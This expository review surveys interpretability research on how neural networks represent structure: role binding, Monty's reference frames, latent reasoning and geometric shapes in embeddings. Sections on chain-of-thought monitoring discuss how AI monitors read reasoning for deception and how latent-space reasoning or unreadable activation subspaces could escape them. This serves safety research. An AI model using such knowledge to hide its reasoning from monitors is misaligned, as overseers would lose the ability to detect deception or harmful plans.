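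- **Linear probes:** Unbinding uses only weighted sums, so the fitted formula directly supplies a probe for each role. In the embedding model EmbeddingGemma, this probe identified the subject 100% of the time, against 99.8% for an ordinary trained probe. In another embedding model, ModernBERT, the figures were 90% and 99%.
- **Sparse autoencoders:** A dictionary can have one direction for each combination of word and role. Zhang and McCoy built dictionaries of this kind from the formula, and they reconstructed activations with an R² of 0.92 to 0.99.

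The dictionary needs 159 directions, for 77 subjects, 77 objects and 5 verbs. It lists "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object" separately, without showing that they involve the same word. Someone who reads only the list would miss the structure that makes the representation systematic.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) give a clearer case in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, which studies a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Earlier work had found 192 directions in the network's activations, one for each combination of the 64 squares and three states (empty, the current player's piece and the opponent's piece). A tensor product probe, with squares as roles and states as fillers, read the board with 99% accuracy using 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the 192 separate directions. They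 could also calculate the 192 directions from this probe. When they used the probe to change a square's state in the activations, the network's predicted moves changed almost exactly as the rules require, so the network uses the information that the probe reads.

### Who chooses the roles?

In all these studies, the researchers chose the roles. Squares are the obvious choice for a board, but even a list of letters allows several choices. McCoy and colleagues studied networks that reverse lists, and compared five ways of assigning roles. Counting positions from the right worked well, but counting from the left worked badly. Counting from both ends reproduced the networks' behaviour at least 99.98% of the time. But this richer scheme can reproduce either of the simpler ones, so its success doesn't show that the networks represent positions from both ends. Networks trained to sort letters alphabetically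 fitted a scheme with no positions, which makes sense because the original order doesn't affect the answer.

McCoy and colleagues also tested the activations at full stops in seven language models. For sentences with varied grammar, roles based on word order fitted much better than roles based on grammatical position. On simple sentences, the roles of subject, verb and object fitted perfectly, so a researcher who had tested only those roles on only those sentences might have concluded that the models store grammar at full stops.

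They also edited an activation to move "clever" from the subject to the object of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". The network then behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is stronger evidence than a good fit, but it doesn't show that the chosen roles are the simplest description of the activation or capture everything in it. An earlier version of the method let software propose the roles, but people would then have to work out what those roles mean.

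### Translating activations into a known code

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, take a different approach. They train a separate network to translate a language model's activations into a vector symbolic code that they designed themselves. The model reads an unfinished analogy, such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico :", and the translator learns to produce

(Denmark ⊙ krone) + (Mexico ⊙ peso)

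where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The code has 4,096 dimensions and a list of 2,996 known concepts. Multiplying the translated vector by "Mexico" should give something close to "peso".

Bronzini and colleagues tested the probe on analogies with different wording, such as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". Across six language models, it found the missing word in an average of 83% of cases, and exactly the missing word and its partner in 76%. The models' own first prediction was correct 8% to 48% of the time. The ten most active directions of a sparse autoencoder included the missing word in 46% of cases. On arithmetic analogies, such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", the probe found no concepts in 89.5% of cases for the two models examined.

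These results don't establish that the models encode answers they don't output, because the test analogies used the same word pairs as the training analogies. The translator, which has at least 55 million parameters, could have learned to supply "peso" whenever it detected "Mexico". Bronzini and colleagues ran a control with scrambled activations, which shows that the probe needs real input but doesn't rule out this explanation. They acknowledge that they can't measure how much the probe itself contributes. The comparison with the autoencoder is also uneven, because only the probe learned from the correct answers.

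The probe's main version only translates in one direction, so it can't test whether the model uses what the probe finds. It was also less accurate on ordinary questions than on analogies. For Llama 3.1, the similarity between the translated and intended codes was 0.53 on ordinary questions and 0.89 on analogies.

### How language models keep track of pairs

A language model can spread a scene across several vectors, because each token has its own activation. A mechanism called attention lets a token collect information from earlier ones. The network computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token it can draw on. It scores each key against the query, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values.

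In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2026) interprets keys as roles, values as fillers and attention as approximate unbinding. If a query about the circle scores 3 against the circle's key and 0 against the square's, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, so the result is mostly the circle's red with a little of the square's blue. The interpretation fits best when keys are nearly at right angles and the weights favour a few tokens. It is a conceptual proposal rather than an experimental finding, but it suggests a plausible reason why models sometimes mix up similar items.

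Experiments give a more detailed picture. Earlier studies, which *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises, found that models often connect items by their order. To find what is in the second box, for example, the model looks up the second item. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this by transferring an activation between two prompts:

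| Position | Original prompt | Other prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They took the activation at the last token of the other prompt and inserted it into the model's run on the original prompt. If the activation carries the position "second", the model should answer "jam". If it carries the name "Ann", the model should answer "ale". If it already points to the answer "pie", the model should answer "pie".

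The models used all three mechanisms, in proportions that depended on the length of the list and the item's position in it. With 20 groups of items, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. A formula combining the three mechanisms matched the models' predicted probabilities with 95% agreement. The same pattern appeared across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. An auditor who tested only short lists would therefore have found the positional mechanism and missed the other two. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that training on images also changed the mixture, moving a model from relying on position towards matching content.

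In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB with arbitrary words. When they swapped the average activations for the two roles, the answer changed to fit the other pattern 5% of the time with a vocabulary of 100 words, and almost always with 500 or more. When each word always had the same role during training, the networks were almost perfect on similar examples, but the swap had almost no effect, so correct answers alone don't show that a network binds words to roles. A simpler type of network without attention developed the same role-binding mechanism, which suggests that varied data matters more than the design of the network. Li and Webb found a similar pattern when networks had to connect entities with attributes.

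A model can also store the right pairing but give the wrong answer. *Legible Failures* (2026) gave models lists of people and obligations, then asked about one person. When the models answered incorrectly, a linear probe could still often find the correct obligation in the activation, with accuracy about 20 percentage points above the baseline.

Whether a monitoring tool can detect these pairings depends on which part of the activation it reads. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) studied a small part of the activation that other researchers had translated into words and proposed as a way to monitor a model's hidden reasoning. A monitor that found "model", "user" and "deceive" there would also need to identify who was deceiving whom. In sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, probes on the full activation identified who did what to whom with 98% to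 99% accuracy. Probes on the translated part were 57% to 59% accurate, where guessing would score 50%. This was slightly below the accuracy for a random part of the same size.

The high scores apply only to pairs the probes were trained on. When Dawlah and colleagues tested the same probes on a new pair, accuracy fell to about 28% even with the full activation, so the probes hadn't learned a general direction for "the one who acts". Removing the translated part disrupted binding in one of the three models, Gemma-3-27B-IT. This suggests that the model uses that part to keep track of roles, even though the probes could barely read the roles from it.

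## Which AI systems work in coordinates or vectors instead of words?

Language models track objects and their attributes in vectors whose structure nobody designed, so researchers need many experiments to find out how they do it. Other AI systems store similar information in coordinates that their builders defined. Systems range from programs whose state is a list of labelled positions, which an outsider can look up, to language models that carry out whole chains of reasoning in unlabelled vectors.

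### Monty and its reference frames

Monty is an open-source program from the Thousand Brains Project, a research group that bases its AI on a theory of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It recognises an object by moving a small sensor over it, as a person might identify a spoon in the dark with one fingertip. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) describes how Monty works and reports the first measurements of its performance.

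At each step, the sensor records a patch of 64 × 64 pixels with depth. Monty reduces the patch to a location, an orientation (which way the surface faces and in which directions it curves) and a few features, such as colour. During training, the researchers supply the object's identity and rotation, and Monty stores each reading at a location in a reference frame, a three-dimensional coordinate system attached to the object. Monty keeps the readings separate, whereas spatial semantic pointers would add them into a single vector.

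To recognise an object, Monty maintains thousands of hypotheses. Each one specifies an object, a rotation, the sensor's location on that object and an evidence score. Suppose that, in two dimensions, a spoon's frame has the end of the handle at (0, 0) and the bowl at (0, 15), in centimetres. The sensor touches the end of a handle and then moves 15 cm straight up. Monty converts this movement into the frame of each hypothesis:

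| Hypothesis | New location in the object's frame | What the sensor should find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upright spoon | (0, 15) | A rounded hollow |
| Upright fork | (0, 15) | Tines |
| Spoon lying with its bowl to the left | (15, 0) | Empty space |

If the sensor finds a rounded hollow, the first hypothesis gains evidence and the other two lose it. A mismatch in colour can't lower a score the way a mismatch in shape can, so a blue spoon can still count as a spoon. Monty uses its first reading to calculate how each stored object could be turned so that one of its surface patches matches the patch under the sensor. This lets it recognise objects at angles it has never encountered.

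Monty can also choose where to move its sensor next. If the two best hypotheses are a mug and a soup can, it lines up the two stored models and moves the sensor to the point where they differ most, on the mug's handle. In tests with a sensor that already followed edges and curves, this raised accuracy only slightly, from 95.6% to 96.4%.

Several copies of the recognition module can work together, each with its own sensor. If one module's hypothesis puts its sensor at the end of an upright spoon's handle, a second module's sensor 15 cm higher should be at the bowl. The first module sends that prediction to the second, which raises the scores of any hypotheses that put its sensor near that point. This process, called voting, requires the modules to agree on positions as well as on the object's name. With more modules, Monty needed fewer steps and was about as accurate.

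### How well Monty recognises household objects

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in a simulator on 77 household objects, each of which it had learned from 14 angles. Random guessing would be right 1.3% of the time.

| Test condition | Correct object | Median rotation error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotations from training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noisy sensor readings | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
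| Noise and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new rotations and every surface bright blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Turning everything blue lowered Monty's recognition accuracy by 15 percentage points, so it uses colour, but it still recognised almost three quarters of the objects without useful colour information. In *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, Goria (2026) moved Monty to a different simulator and got similar results. Monty recognised the object in 220 of 231 trials (95%) at familiar rotations, and in 201 or 202 of 231 (87%) with random rotations and noise.

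Leadholm and colleagues also compared Monty with vision transformers, a standard type of neural network for images. After one view of each object, Monty's accuracy was about 50%, while a network trained from scratch reached about 30%. A network already trained on 14 million images learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty, but was much worse at estimating their rotation. When the systems learned the objects one at a time, the network forgot earlier ones, while Monty's accuracy fell only slightly.

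The comparison isn't entirely even. The networks trained without the altered copies of images that engineers often add to enlarge small datasets. Monty could also take up to 500 readings of an object, with exact locations from the simulator, while the networks got one image. But Monty, which is designed to move around objects, was limited to a single viewpoint.

### What an outsider can see in Monty

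At any moment, someone can list Monty's hypotheses and see, for example, that the leading one is a mug on its side with the sensor on the handle. If several rotations of an object keep fitting the sensor readings equally well, Monty reports them as indistinguishable. The Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ* says the group deliberately made the first version easy to interpret and left out components that are closer to real neurons. The group may add some later, which could make future versions harder to interpret.

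Even Monty's labelled numbers need careful interpretation. Goria points out that the evidence scores rank the hypotheses but are not probabilities, so a score twice as high doesn't mean that a hypothesis is twice as likely.

Goria also extended Monty to estimate an object's mass and centre of mass by watching it fly through the air. Without air resistance, a heavy object and a light one follow the same path if their weight is distributed in the same way, so the flight reveals the centre of mass but not the total mass. After eight throws, the error for the centre of mass was about 1% of the initial uncertainty, while the error for the mass was still 74%. The system's entry for mass therefore mostly reflected the starting assumption.

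A list of hypotheses can also leave out the right answer. Goria tested the extended system on four boxes that looked identical but had a weight hidden in different places. Ordinary Monty was correct 25% of the time, the same as guessing. When motion counted as evidence for every hypothesis, the system was correct 79% of the time after three throws. A separate module that used the same physics, but read Monty's hypotheses only once, before the throws, reached 68%. The true object and rotation were often missing from Monty's shortlist at that point. When the module read the hypotheses again after every throw, it reached 84%, which was not significantly different from 79%. A monitoring tool that read the hypotheses only once could also miss the right answer.

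### Reference frames for abstract concepts

The Thousand Brains Theory proposes that the neocortex consists of many similar columns, each less than a millimetre wide, and that each column learns complete models of objects in reference frames. The theory extends this account to everything people know, including societies and mathematics. This extension is a conjecture, which the Thousand Brains Project presents as a belief. The project says it is still working out how Monty could place the members of a newly met family on a family tree. Monty's frames also have at most three dimensions, so they could not represent even the four-axis taste space.

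The theory is also incomplete for physical objects. In *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) propose how columns could represent objects made of other objects, but the experiments by Leadholm and colleagues didn't test this. According to the Thousand Brains Project's *Object Behaviors*, the theory so far explains only static structure. The document proposes extending it to objects that change, such as a stapler that opens and closes.

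The conjecture draws on research into how brains map space. A place cell is a neuron that fires when an animal is at a particular location. A grid cell fires at many locations that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Nautilus' *New Evidence for the Strange Geometry of Thought* (2019) describes the proposal by Gärdenfors and three neuroscientists that these cells also map conceptual spaces.

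*Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* summarises the best-known evidence, a 2016 experiment with pictures of birds. The birds varied in neck length and leg length, so each bird was a point in a two-dimensional space, and some points were paired with Christmas symbols. Participants watched a bird change shape for a second, imagined the change continuing for four more seconds, and chose the symbol that the bird would reach. Brain scans showed a six-fold pattern like the one that appears when people navigate a physical space. The researchers urged caution because such scans measure large groups of neurons rather than individual cells.

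Recordings from single neurons provide more direct evidence. *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps* cites studies in rodents and monkeys that found grid-like firing in spaces defined by visual landmarks or sound frequencies. But the pattern doesn't appear everywhere. *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* reports only "incomplete evidence" of it when people thought about others' social traits, and the study of vowels found a pattern without six-fold symmetry.

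Researchers also disagree about why such codes would appear. The Thousand Brains Project believes that evolution reused the brain's navigation machinery for other knowledge. *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells* (Mok and Love, 2019) shows that a general learning algorithm that groups similar inputs can produce grid-like patterns without any navigation machinery. The patterns emerge in spatial tasks because an animal visits most of the floor fairly evenly. Conceptual tasks cover their spaces more sparsely, so the same algorithm produces different patterns. *A neural model to transfer grid-like spatial representations to conceptual domains* (Hosoya, 2026) still describes the origin of conceptual grid cells as a fundamental question.

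### One model for rooms and words

Haga, Oseki and Fukai (2025), in *A unified neural representation model for spatial and conceptual computations*, built a model that produces both spatial and conceptual codes. It treats positions in a room and words in a text as states that follow one another. For each pair of states, it calculates

SI(s, s′) = log SR(s, s′) − log P(s′)

Here SR(s, s′) measures how often state s′ follows state s, with later visits counting for less, and P(s′) is how common s′ is overall. The score is high if s′ often follows soon after s, and not just because s′ is common everywhere. The model then compresses these scores into vectors with no negative entries.

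In a simulated room with 900 positions, about 28% of the 100 entries in these vectors had a grid-like pattern. A version that favoured vectors with few active entries produced patterns like those of place cells instead. The grid-like version could also track a moving agent. It found the correct path in about 969 of 1,000 trials, given only a starting point and ten movements.

Haga and colleagues then applied the same procedure to text from English Wikipedia containing 9,376 different words. Many vector entries responded mainly to words on one topic, so they could be named a "president cell" or a "game cell". They were more specific to single concepts than the entries of GloVe and other standard word vectors.

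These axes acquired recognisable meanings without any human labels. Not allowing negative entries may help, because it rules out most rotations of the axes, which would make some entries negative. But the axes' names come from the ten words that activate each entry most strongly, so they may not describe what the entry does for other words. Although the entries resemble brain cells, this doesn't show that the brain uses the same procedure.

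### Maps and scenes

Robots also build explicit maps. In simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), a robot maps its surroundings while working out where it is on the map. In one common approach, the robot keeps many guesses about its position, shifts each one as it moves, and discards those that don't fit what its sensors detect. Monty does much the same on the surface of an object, as the Thousand Brains Project acknowledges. A person can compare a robot's map with the actual room and see which walls are in the wrong place on the map.

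Other researchers have used maps for individual objects. Leadholm and colleagues describe a robot from 2014 that recognised an object by locating its own viewpoint on an imaginary sphere around it. A more recent system combined touch with SLAM to reconstruct an object's shape as it was handled, but didn't keep the reconstruction to recognise the object later.

Goria's experiments also tested whether an explicit description of a scene improves predictions about it. One predictor represented an object's position, rotation and distribution of mass, and applied the laws of motion. Another was a regression that started from the path of a point mass and learned corrections from examples. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual landing points.

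| Test | Explicit description | Regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple shapes with hidden weights, after eight throws | 1.1 cm | 3.1 cm |
| The same kind of shapes, turned 180° from the training throws | 1.1 cm | 5.0 cm |
| Household objects without hidden weights, after eight throws | 0.7 cm | 0.5 cm |

The explicit description helped most when the test went beyond the examples, and it gave no advantage for ordinary objects whose flight was easy to predict. A neural network trained on 4,000 simulated objects did nearly as well as the explicit predictor when the objects' hidden weights resembled those in its training, but its error stayed at about 5 cm when they didn't.

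The test favours the explicit predictor because the simulated objects obeyed the same laws of motion that Goria had built into it, and because it started with accurate measurements. When the system had to track objects in depth images, its error rose to between 9 and 13 cm. The error was about as large even when the system had the correct distribution of mass, so most of it came from measuring the launch. Someone checking an explicit scene therefore has to check both the perception that produced it and the reasoning that uses it.

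### Reasoning in vectors

Many language models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. To produce each token, the network computes a final activation, converts it into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and picks a token. It then uses that token as input to produce the next one.

Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought) is a method from Meta that lets a model reason in vectors instead of words. *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?* explains that the model feeds its final activation directly back in as the next input, without converting it to probabilities. This is called latent reasoning because it takes place in the model's latent space, the space of its activations.

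Suppose a model is choosing a fruit for a recipe, and its final activation gives mango a probability of 0.6 and lemon 0.4. If it writes "mango", the next input is the vector for "mango", as it would be if the probability had been 0.99. In latent reasoning, the next input is the whole activation, which can also encode that lemon was a close second.

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits. A model is unlikely to use all of that capacity, but it can pass on far more than one word. *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* gives two other reasons for reasoning in vectors. Written reasoning uses computation on words such as "the" and "is", and language may have no good way to express some useful intermediate thoughts.

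According to a Turing Post comparison, latent reasoning may need fewer steps but requires new training methods, whereas reinforcement learning already works naturally with written tokens. Early public examples of latent reasoning were about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

Other systems reason or predict in vectors. Meta's Large Concept Models predict a vector for the next sentence instead of predicting the next token. Joint-embedding world models predict a vector for a hidden or future part of a scene, without reproducing every pixel. In latent visual reasoning, a model mixes vectors that represent image content into its written reasoning.

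| Method | What the model produces at each step | What an outsider can read directly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written chain of thought | A token | The text |
| Coconut | An activation | Unlabelled numbers |
| Large Concept Model | A sentence vector | A sentence, once a decoder has converted the vector |
| Joint-embedding world model | A predicted vector for part of a scene | Unlabelled numbers |
| Latent visual reasoning | Tokens and image-related vectors | Only the tokens |

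A sentence decoder makes a Large Concept Model easier to follow, but the decoded sentence could omit something in the vector that affects the next step. With a world model, researchers often have to infer what the vectors contain from what the model can predict. Goria notes that video models have learned some intuitive physics, although a 2023 study found such models close to chance at inferring hidden properties like mass. In Goria's system, the estimated mass is a separate entry that someone can inspect, even if the value is unreliable.

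### Written reasoning and the case for monitoring it

Safety researchers value written reasoning because people, or other AI systems, can check it for signs of deception or harmful plans. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, OpenAI researcher Korbak (2025) argues that this works because current models have to write down their reasoning on difficult tasks and struggle to keep information out of it even when told to.

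Within a single step, a transformer language model passes information only upwards through a fixed number of layers. Attention lets a later token use earlier activations, but only those from lower layers. To send a result from the top layer back to the bottom for further processing, the model has to write a token, so a long calculation has to pass through text that people can read. Coconut adds a second way to send results back, using vectors that have no labels.

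Korbak lists four threats to monitoring. Models' writing could drift away from readable English, training could put direct or indirect pressure on what they write, and developers could switch to designs that reason more heavily in latent space. Korbak calls this last threat "probably most worrying", because people could no longer monitor those designs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also considers monitoring valuable but easy to lose, and recommends it as one of several layers of protection.

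Written reasoning isn't a complete record either. Turing Post describes it as partly readable and not always faithful, meaning the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Readers still have to check whether the model relied on that text.

Eric Drexler makes a more optimistic case for vectors in *LLMs and Beyond* (2025). He argues that language models already do their main processing in latent space and produce words only at the output. A sparse autoencoder separates an activation into dozens of weighted concepts from a learned vocabulary of millions. On this view, people can recover the vectors' meanings.

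Drexler also proposes Large Knowledge Models, which would move much of a model's knowledge out of its parameters and into a separate store of vectors. Developers could correct one bundle of vectors without retraining the model. Each bundle could also be linked to its sources, so a reader could see where a piece of knowledge came from, but they would still need some way to check that the vectors represent the source accurately.

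Drexler's argument counters the claim that latent representations are unreadable in principle, but it is more about ordinary activations and stored knowledge than about monitoring reasoning. Sparse autoencoders also have to find the right concepts, and Drexler's own figures show how hard it might be to find them all. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for more than 10²⁰ directions that are at least 81 degrees apart, and a dictionary of ten million concepts would cover at most one in 10¹³ of them. A model probably uses only a tiny fraction of these directions, but the dictionary might not include the ones that matter for a particular plan.

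Training could also make latent reasoning harder to decode than ordinary activations. When a model writes out each step, its final activation has to produce a sensible word, but when the model feeds that activation back to itself, the activation only has to be useful for the next step. *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?* still makes a case for such models, although its author thinks there is about an 80% chance that the main point is wrong.

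Korbak and the Frontier Model Forum both recommend that developers measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning. Such measurements could help settle the disagreement with Drexler. Researchers could give one monitor a model's written reasoning and another the concepts decoded from a latent reasoner, then compare how often each detects behaviour that the researchers planted.

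## Do ordinary neural networks form geometric structures unprompted?

The way a model arranges its vectors affects how easily people can decode them. Language models are trained only to predict the next token, but researchers have found circles, curves, rough maps and tree-like arrangements among their vectors.

Researchers often look for geometric structures with principal component analysis (PCA). This method finds the direction in which a cloud of points spreads out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two or three directions leaves out how they vary in the thousands of other dimensions.

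### Circles, curves and maps

The early findings date from 2023 and 2024 and concern models that are now old and small. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for concepts that need more than one direction to represent them. They reasoned that a sparse autoencoder, which has to use few directions at a time, would cover a circle with many similar directions. So they grouped the autoencoder's similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

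A plot can look like a single shape when it combines two simpler concepts, so Engels and colleagues tested whether they could split each group. A group might split into two independent quantities, such as latitude and longitude, or into alternatives that never occur together, such as dog breeds. The weekday group was harder to split than typical groups.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted the same GPT-2 years in three dimensions and found a winding curve. The years lay along it in almost perfect chronological order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. In an embedding model from OpenAI, the dates of the year formed a loop, and the names of colours formed another in the order of the colour wheel. The colour loop may be compatible with the bowl-shaped surface that Bhalla and colleagues found in a different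 model, because Modell and colleagues left out very bright and weakly saturated colours, leaving colours that differed mainly in hue.

The evidence that language models form internal maps comes from linear probes. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 models and trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 on places the probe hadn't trained on. R² was 0.84 for the years historical figures died, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City.

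A probe is trained on the correct coordinates, so it could learn some of the geography itself. Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that if a model stored only which country each place is in, a probe could learn where the countries are and still score well. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probes' training data. The probes did worse on the omitted countries but much better than chance, and tended to put them in the right direction but at the wrong location. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself represents space.

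*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) gives more reason for doubt. Barenholtz repeated the test with static vectors, where each word or Wikipedia article has one fixed vector based on the words that occur around it. The table shows results for places with their own article vector. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and true latitude among places in the same country.

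| Source of the vectors | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Order within countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 |
| Static article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 |

Knowing only the country of each place would give an R² of about 0.96, better than any of these. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every set of vectors predicted the missing coordinates worse than guessing their average. The static vectors seem to reflect regional vocabulary. For example, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising", while the names of western places are closer to the names of American universities such as Purdue.

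The probes therefore mostly recover which country a place is in, but Llama-2's activations also contain some information about where places are within a country. After Barenholtz removed the part of the activations that country could predict, a new probe still ordered places within countries, with a correlation of about 0.55 for latitude.

Researchers can also recover the chronological order of texts without training a probe. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) built a time axis from the embeddings of a few early and a few late texts, just as one can build a sweetness axis from example foods. The axis put US presidents' State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 in roughly the right order. Since the topics of speeches change over the years, the axis may track vocabulary more than time.

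### Why the months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain many of these shapes by how often words occur near each other. They score each pair of words by approximately

log( P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)) )

where P(i, j) is how often words i and j occur together and P(i) · P(j) is how often they would do so by chance. If two words occur together twice as often as chance, the score is log 2, or about 0.69.

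In English Wikipedia, the score for two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are. For example, January and March have about the same score as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount leaves the score unchanged. Word2vec, an older method for producing word vectors, learns vectors whose dot products approximate these scores, so the shape the vectors form can be calculated from the scores.

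A made-up example with four seasons shows how. Suppose that each season has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to its neighbours and 0.1 to the opposite season:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

We want four vectors whose dot products are the numbers in this table. To find them, we look for eigenvectors, which are patterns that keep their proportions when multiplied by the table. Take the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), which contrasts winter with summer. The winter row gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, the spring row 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the summer row 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 and the autumn row 0. The result is the original pattern times 0.9, and this multiplier is its eigenvalue. There are four such patterns:

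| Pattern | Eigenvalue | Contrast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.1 | None |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.9 | Winter against summer |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.9 | Spring against autumn |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.1 | Winter and summer against spring and autumn |

Each pattern gives every season one coordinate, which we get by scaling the pattern to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The first pattern gives all the seasons the same coordinate, so it doesn't separate them. The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.9 put winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67). These points lie on a circle in calendar order. The last pattern moves winter and summer up by 0.16 and spring and autumn down by 0.16, which makes the ring slightly wavy.

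The symmetry makes the two middle eigenvalues equal, because shifting the winter–summer contrast by one season turns it into the spring–autumn contrast. The seasons therefore spread equally in both directions and form a circle instead of an ellipse.

Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the coordinates are sine and cosine waves. For months, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues and produce the circle, while faster waves add ripples. Years don't wrap around, so the waves produce an open, rippled curve. The predicted shapes closely matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia and activations in the language model Gemma 2 2B. The curve for years had kinks at the two world wars because the many articles about them disturb the symmetry.

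Karkada and colleagues also tested whether the months would still form a circle without direct evidence of how often they appear together. They altered the Wikipedia statistics so that every pair of months occurred together exactly as often as chance would predict, which removes the same information as deleting every sentence that mentions two months. They then calculated vectors with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. They left "May" out when finding the plane of the circle because it is also a verb.

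The circle survived because many other words vary with the seasons. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" does the opposite. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the circle, but adding number words was not. The vectors were also compressed into too few dimensions to reproduce every score, so they kept the broad seasonal pattern that many words share. With enough dimensions, they would in theory have reproduced the altered scores between months. The experiment used only word vectors, so it doesn't show what a language model would learn from text without those sentences.

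### Categories and hierarchies

The same calculation produces other shapes when the similarities follow a different pattern. Suppose four breeds of dog have a similarity of 0.5 to one another and 1 to themselves. The eigenvalues are 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The three equal ones place the breeds at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, where every pair is equally far apart. In general, equally similar categories form a simplex, the simplest kind of polytope (a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions). *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) describes earlier work that found categories at the corners of a simplex in the final layer of classification networks, and later work that extended the result to language models.

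For a hierarchy, let bird and fish have a similarity of 0.5, flower and tree also 0.5, and any animal and plant 0.1. The patterns are now:

| Pattern (bird, fish, flower, tree) | Eigenvalue | Contrast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.7 | None |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1.3 | Animals against plants |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | Bird against fish |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0.5 | Flower against tree |

The broad division between animals and plants has a larger eigenvalue than the finer divisions. In this example, the offset from "animal" to "bird" is also perpendicular to the vector for "animal", if we represent "animal" by the midpoint of bird and fish. On the first three coordinates, bird is at (0.65, 0.57, 0.5) and fish at (0.65, 0.57, −0.5), so the midpoint is (0.65, 0.57, 0) and the offset is (0, 0, 0.5).

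Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, develop this account for whole trees. They use WordNet, a database that links words by "is a kind of", and find that words separated by more links occur together less often. From this, they prove that in regular trees, the main directions should separate broad branches first and then finer ones. Across many 15-word trees from WordNet, this prediction matched word2vec and Gemma 2B vectors much better than it matched the same vectors with the words shuffled.

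The test covers a narrow part of language, because Nava and Wyart chose words with only one sense in their vocabulary and trees in which every branch divides in two. For Gemma, the test used unembedding vectors rather than activations. The model uses unembedding vectors to turn its final activation into a score for each word.

Park and colleagues had earlier found roughly perpendicular offsets in language models. They argued that the offsets are perpendicular because changing "bird" to "fish" should leave "animal" untouched. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same angles in vectors calculated from word co-occurrence alone. The right angles are therefore not evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchy, though a model might still use them.

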